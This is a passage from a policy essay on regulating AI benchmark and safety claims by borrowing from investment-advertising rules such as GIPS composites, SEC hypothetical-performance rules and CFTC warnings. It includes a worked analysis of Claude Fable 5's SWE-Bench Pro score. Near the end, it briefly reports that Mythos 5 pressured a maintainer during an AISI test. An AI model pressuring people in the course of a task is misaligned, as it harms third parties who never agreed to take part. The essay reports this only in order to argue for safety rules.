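Outsiders also need to see scores to find faults in them. Singh and colleagues used public leaderboard records to study Chatbot Arena. If only qualified buyers could see a developer's results, outsiders couldn't do such studies, and the buyers would lose the benefit of them. A regulator could apply the condition to advertisements but not to research papers, as the SEC's rule does. System cards would be hard to classify, though, because they inform researchers and also help to sell the model.

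A ban protects even readers who ignore caveats. But if it covered all benchmark scores, a developer could still call its model "the best for coding" without having to show any evidence. FINRA's rules already have a similar effect, since brokers may now project a return but not show the backtest behind it. A broad ban on accurate scores would also be hard to defend under the First Amendment. A narrow ban would be easier to justify, such as one on advertising a product with the score of a version that customers cannot use.

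### Live results and records

The National Futures Association bars its members from advertising a system's hypothetical results once they have three months of actual ones. An equivalent rule would give AI buyers the evidence they most want, but few models would last long enough for it to apply. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 9 November it had released versions 5.1 and 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The first two versions therefore lasted an average of about two and a half months.

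Developers also have no agreed measure of results in use, except for some safety claims, where anyone with access to the conversations can count how often a model misbehaves. A regulator could reasonably require a developer that advertises a forecast of that rate, such as OpenAI's, to publish the actual rate once it has measured it.

Record-keeping would be the easiest of these rules to adopt, because evaluation software can log every prompt, answer and grade automatically. CFA Institute's *SEC Marketing Rule* (2026), slides from the professional body for investment managers, recommends that advisers document how they decided to use hypothetical performance and who received it. An AI developer could similarly record its judgements, such as why it chose one benchmark and dropped another.

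Records are of little use until somebody inspects them. The investment adviser F-Squared advertised a false track record for five years without documents to support it. The SEC routinely examines advisers, whereas the FTC generally sees a company's files only after opening an investigation. Requiring AI developers to keep test logs would therefore deter false claims less than record-keeping rules for advisers do, unless an agency had the power and staff to inspect the logs.

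### Complete reporting under GIPS

The most detailed rules on complete reporting come from the investment industry itself. CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) sets out voluntary standards, known as GIPS, for calculating and presenting returns. Their central device is the composite, a group of accounts that a firm manages with the same strategy. The industry adopted composites to prevent abuses such as cherry-picking, which began to surface in the mid-1980s, according to The Spaulding Group's *Briefly, What is GIPS?*

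A firm must put every actual, fee-paying account in at least one composite if it has discretion over the account, meaning that it can carry out its strategy there. The composite's return is the average across its accounts, weighted by size. Suppose a firm runs three accounts with one strategy. A $6 million account earned 4%, a $3 million account earned 10% and a $1 million account earned 25%. The composite return is

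$$0.6 \times 4\% + 0.3 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 25\% = 7.9\%$$

Without the composite, the firm could advertise the 25%. The rules also prevent the firm from improving the average later by rearranging the accounts. If the $6 million client leaves, the 4% stays in the historical record. The firm may not redefine the composite for past years, or move accounts between composites because of its own tactical changes.

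The firm must report at least five years of annual returns, or the composite's whole history if that is shorter, and build up to ten years. If a composite has more than five accounts, the report must also give the number of accounts and a measure of how much their returns differed. The firm must keep a list of all its composites, including closed ones for at least five years. Any prospective client may ask for the list and for a report on any composite. The firm must comply in full, so it can't follow the standards only for its best strategy or claim to comply "except for" a particular requirement.

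GIPS also bars firms from annualising returns for periods of less than a year, which would have ruled out Titan's 2,700% figure. It also bars them from linking actual performance to historical theoretical performance, which would have ruled out combining AlphaSector's simulated and real years into one record.

A firm may hire an independent verifier to test whether its policies for composites and calculations meet the standards and whether it follows those policies throughout the business. A verified firm must state that verification "does not provide assurance on the accuracy of any specific performance report." To get that assurance, the firm can commission a separate examination of a particular composite. Clients could easily think "verified" means somebody has checked the number in front of them, and "audited" could mislead AI buyers in the same way.

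Under a related SEC rule, an adviser that advertises the results of one portfolio must include all others with substantially similar strategies, unless leaving some out does not make the results materially higher. Some commenters wanted to show a single "representative account" instead. The SEC refused because an adviser could pick one with unusually high returns, though it allowed such an account alongside the full results. Except for private funds, advisers must also give returns over one, five and ten years with equal prominence.

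The SEC exempts hypothetical performance from these requirements, and GIPS composites cover only real assets. If a firm backtests 500 strategies and launches one, neither set of rules makes it report the other 499. Firms must therefore report live results completely but not simulated ones, even though they can simulate thousands of results without investing real money. Requiring AI developers to report all their test results would go further than any rule for backtests described here.

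### What an AI composite would contain

The simplest AI composite would contain every run of the released model on one benchmark under the same settings. The developer would publish the average and the spread, and could not quote its best run. This is a modest demand, since some developers already average several runs. If a benchmark is very expensive to run, a regulator could accept a single run as long as the developer disclosed that there was only one.

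A second requirement could be modeled on GIPS's list of composites. A developer would list every benchmark on which it had scored the released model, along with any it had stopped using in the past five years. Buyers would then notice if the developer dropped a benchmark just as its model began to do badly on it. The list would need to include reasons for dropping benchmarks, because OpenAI had good reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. Developers might respond by testing less, or by relying on informal tests that they did not call benchmarks. They might also need to keep secret the content of some tests of dangerous abilities, but they could still list those tests.

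Fee-paying accounts are easy to identify, but model versions are harder to count because a developer saves many during training and never intends to sell most of them. If every saved copy counted, the total would be enormous and of little use to readers. If only "release candidates" counted, the developer could avoid the rule by calling its versions something else. A more workable rule would count every version the developer scored on the advertised benchmark after a date fixed in advance. The developer should also report the spread of the scores, because luck can raise the top score less among 27 similar versions than among 27 unrelated ones.

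Even with this boundary, a developer that tests often to catch faults early would report a higher count than one that tests rarely, and readers might wrongly take the higher count as a sign of manipulation. Developers could avoid this problem by choosing a version first and then advertising only its score on new questions.

A composite does not fix faults in the benchmark itself, since an average over five runs on broken tasks is still wrong. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes making leaderboards responsible for addressing these faults, under the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail." The trail would include audit results, any unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks.

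### One coding score and three statements

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported a score of 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark in which OpenAI later found many broken tasks. R&D World (2026) lists 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, and took that figure from Anthropic's system card. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gave the 80.3% to Fable 5. The difference is trivial, but it shows how easily one version's score can be reported as another's.

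A warning for the 80.0% in the style of the CFTC's, adapted from the text in the Code of Federal Regulations, might read:

> These results come from a benchmark, and benchmarks have inherent limitations. The results do not represent actual use by customers. Because no customer relied on the model's answers, the results may overstate or understate the effect of factors such as unclear instructions. People design benchmarks with the benefit of hindsight. We do not claim that any customer will achieve similar results.

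A buyer would learn from the disclaimer that the score came from a test, which the benchmark's name already suggests. The same disclaimer would appear beside the 69.2% that Anthropic reported for its older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so it could not help anyone choose between the two models.

Digital Applied (2026) describes how Anthropic produced its scores. With those details, an explanation in the style of the SEC's rule might read:

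> Claude Fable 5 passed the tests for 80% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which come from public code projects. We ran the model five times at its highest effort setting and averaged the results. Cheaper settings may score lower. We took rivals' scores from their own publications and did not rerun the tests. If a safeguard blocks Fable 5 during a task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. A fix that passes the tests may still not be good enough for a project's maintainers to accept.

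This is much more useful. A buyer who plans to use a cheaper setting would know that the 80% may not apply, and a buyer comparing Fable 5 with a rival would know that the two companies may have tested differently. A security firm might ask how often the older model takes over. On another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. But buyers still could not tell whether Anthropic had picked its best benchmark or its best version.

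A complete-reporting rule would fill that gap. In this statement, the letters stand for figures that only Anthropic could supply:

> We scored Fable 5 on N coding benchmarks, and our website lists every result. They include 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. Our five runs on SWE-Bench Pro ranged from A% to B%. Before release, we scored V versions on this benchmark, with results from C% to D%. The website also lists the coding benchmarks we have stopped using in the past five years, and why.

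By a rough calculation, the number of versions tried would matter mainly when models' scores are close. A score of 80% on 731 tasks has a standard error of at most about 1.5 percentage points. If Anthropic had picked the best of ten equally good versions with independent errors, the score would be about 2.3 points too high on average. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the excess would be about one point. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points, so luck in choosing a version could not plausibly explain its lead. But it could account for much of Fable 5's 2.2-point lead over another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

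None of these statements would include the largest uncertainty, because OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro a month after the launch. The engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks to be broken. Fable 5 passed about 585 tasks, so it must have passed at least 336 of the 482 sound ones, and its score on those could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. For Opus 4.8, the range is 53% to 100%. Ganhotra's second score on a cleaner subset would replace these ranges with a single figure for each model.

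Under GIPS, a firm that finds a material error in a report must correct it, send the new version to current clients who received the old one, and make every reasonable effort to reach prospective clients who did. A similar rule would require an AI developer to update its launch page after learning that a benchmark cited there was faulty. The rule would need different wording because the error would be in someone else's test.

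### The case against mandated disclosure

Even the best of these statements helps only if somebody reads and uses it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that people rarely do. They found several hundred statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois that require one party to give another information for a decision, such as a lender's loan terms.

The two law professors reviewed studies from many fields and found that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose." They accept that such laws address a real problem, because people face unfamiliar and complex choices when dealing with experienced companies, and they find it plausible that more information leads to better decisions. They blame the technique itself, which requires the lawmaker to identify the right information, the company to assemble and present it, and the recipient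 to notice, understand and apply it. If each of five such steps succeeded 80% of the time, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize the standard disclosure that a lawmaker designs for everyone who faces a given choice, but they don't claim that information never helps anyone. They offer no replacement because they doubt that any single method could solve so many different problems. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

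*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) argues that one harm of disclosure is that it drives out better regulation. The CFTC's history fits this argument, since the agency proposed a ban on simulated results in 1980, settled for a warning and has kept the warning ever since. California's SB 53 may be another example, because the legislature dropped third-party audits but kept the reporting duties. Neither case proves the argument, because a ban on all backtests would have removed some useful information and California might have dropped the audits anyway. The book advises policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then work out what would reduce them.

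Other scholars think this goes too far. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. Bubb, in *TMI?*, treats the best design for disclosure as an open question. CFA Institute argues that standard reports make it easier for investors to compare firms and give them more confidence in the figures. Ganhotra argues that because companies already use coding scores to decide which tools to buy, the people who publish them should show why the scores deserve trust.

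The objection is convincing against a fixed warning, because every reader has to make the same vague adjustment. It is weaker against complete reporting, because most buyers would not need to read the reports themselves. A journalist could notice that a benchmark was missing from a developer's list, and a rival would have a commercial reason to check. Many people learned of OpenAI's audits without ever having examined a SWE-bench task. But this defence works only if experts check the reports and buyers hear what they find, and both are more likely for a famous model than for a small company's product.

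### Scores without a common unit

Investment returns are comparable because they all measure money. A client who earned 9% on bonds and 9% on shares gained the same amount per dollar from each, although the risks differed. AI scores have no common unit. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored from 80.0% to 95.0% on three coding benchmarks and 65.5%, give or take 6.2 points, on a fourth. None of these scores measures the share of a customer's coding work that the model can do.

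Even two editions of one benchmark can give different results. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presents a harder edition of a test that grades whether code is good enough to merge. Its reference solutions change 67% more files, on average, than those in the old edition.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
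| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2 fell from third to last among these six models. An average over several benchmarks would therefore depend heavily on which benchmarks the developer included and how it weighted them. A composite return makes sense for accounts that follow one strategy, but an AI composite should not combine results from different benchmarks. Complete reporting across several benchmarks has to list the results separately.

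A software company considering an AI model can run it on fifty of its own past tasks and see within days how many it completes acceptably, whereas an investor who tries a strategy for a few days learns almost nothing. Companies that can run such trials therefore need less disclosure, but trials don't help buyers who lack the skill to judge the results.

### Short lives and errors in both directions

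GIPS calls for five to ten years of returns, and no AI model stays current for that long. A model can generate far more evidence per month than a trading strategy because many people use it every day, but only the developer and its customers have most of that evidence.

A record of the developer might be more useful than a record of the model. A composite's record continues after individual accounts close, and GIPS lets a firm keep using the record of a business it has bought if nearly all the decision-makers stay, the decision process stays largely intact and records support the figures. AI developers replace their models quickly but change their testing and advertising habits more slowly. A regulator or research group could publish, for each developer, the average gap between its launch scores and the scores outside testers later obtained on the same benchmarks. Buyers could then adjust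 the developer's next launch scores by that gap before outsiders had tested the new model.

Benchmark errors can lower scores as well as raise them, as on SWE-bench Verified, so a rule to discount every score would lead buyers to underestimate some models. Complete reporting avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that errors push scores in one direction. It also works for tests of dangerous abilities, where the lowest score makes the developer look best. A developer that tested ten versions would have to report the version that did best at making a weapon as well as the nine that failed.

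### Harm to people who bought nothing

A client who invests because of a misleading backtest loses money, but a false safety claim can harm people who never saw it. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured in AISI's test had not bought the model or agreed to take part, so no statement to customers could have protected that person.

Better information for buyers could increase the danger. Digital Applied reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and that Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable 5's safeguards. A customer who knows this has a reason to prefer the model with fewer safeguards, while other people bear much of the added risk. Anthropic limits who can use Mythos, but a buyer could choose a competitor with weaker protections.

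Safety claims need rules that work even if no customer reads anything. Two such rules would require companies to substantiate claims before release and to keep records that an inspector can examine. An audience condition would add little, because it protects only the people who read the advertisement.
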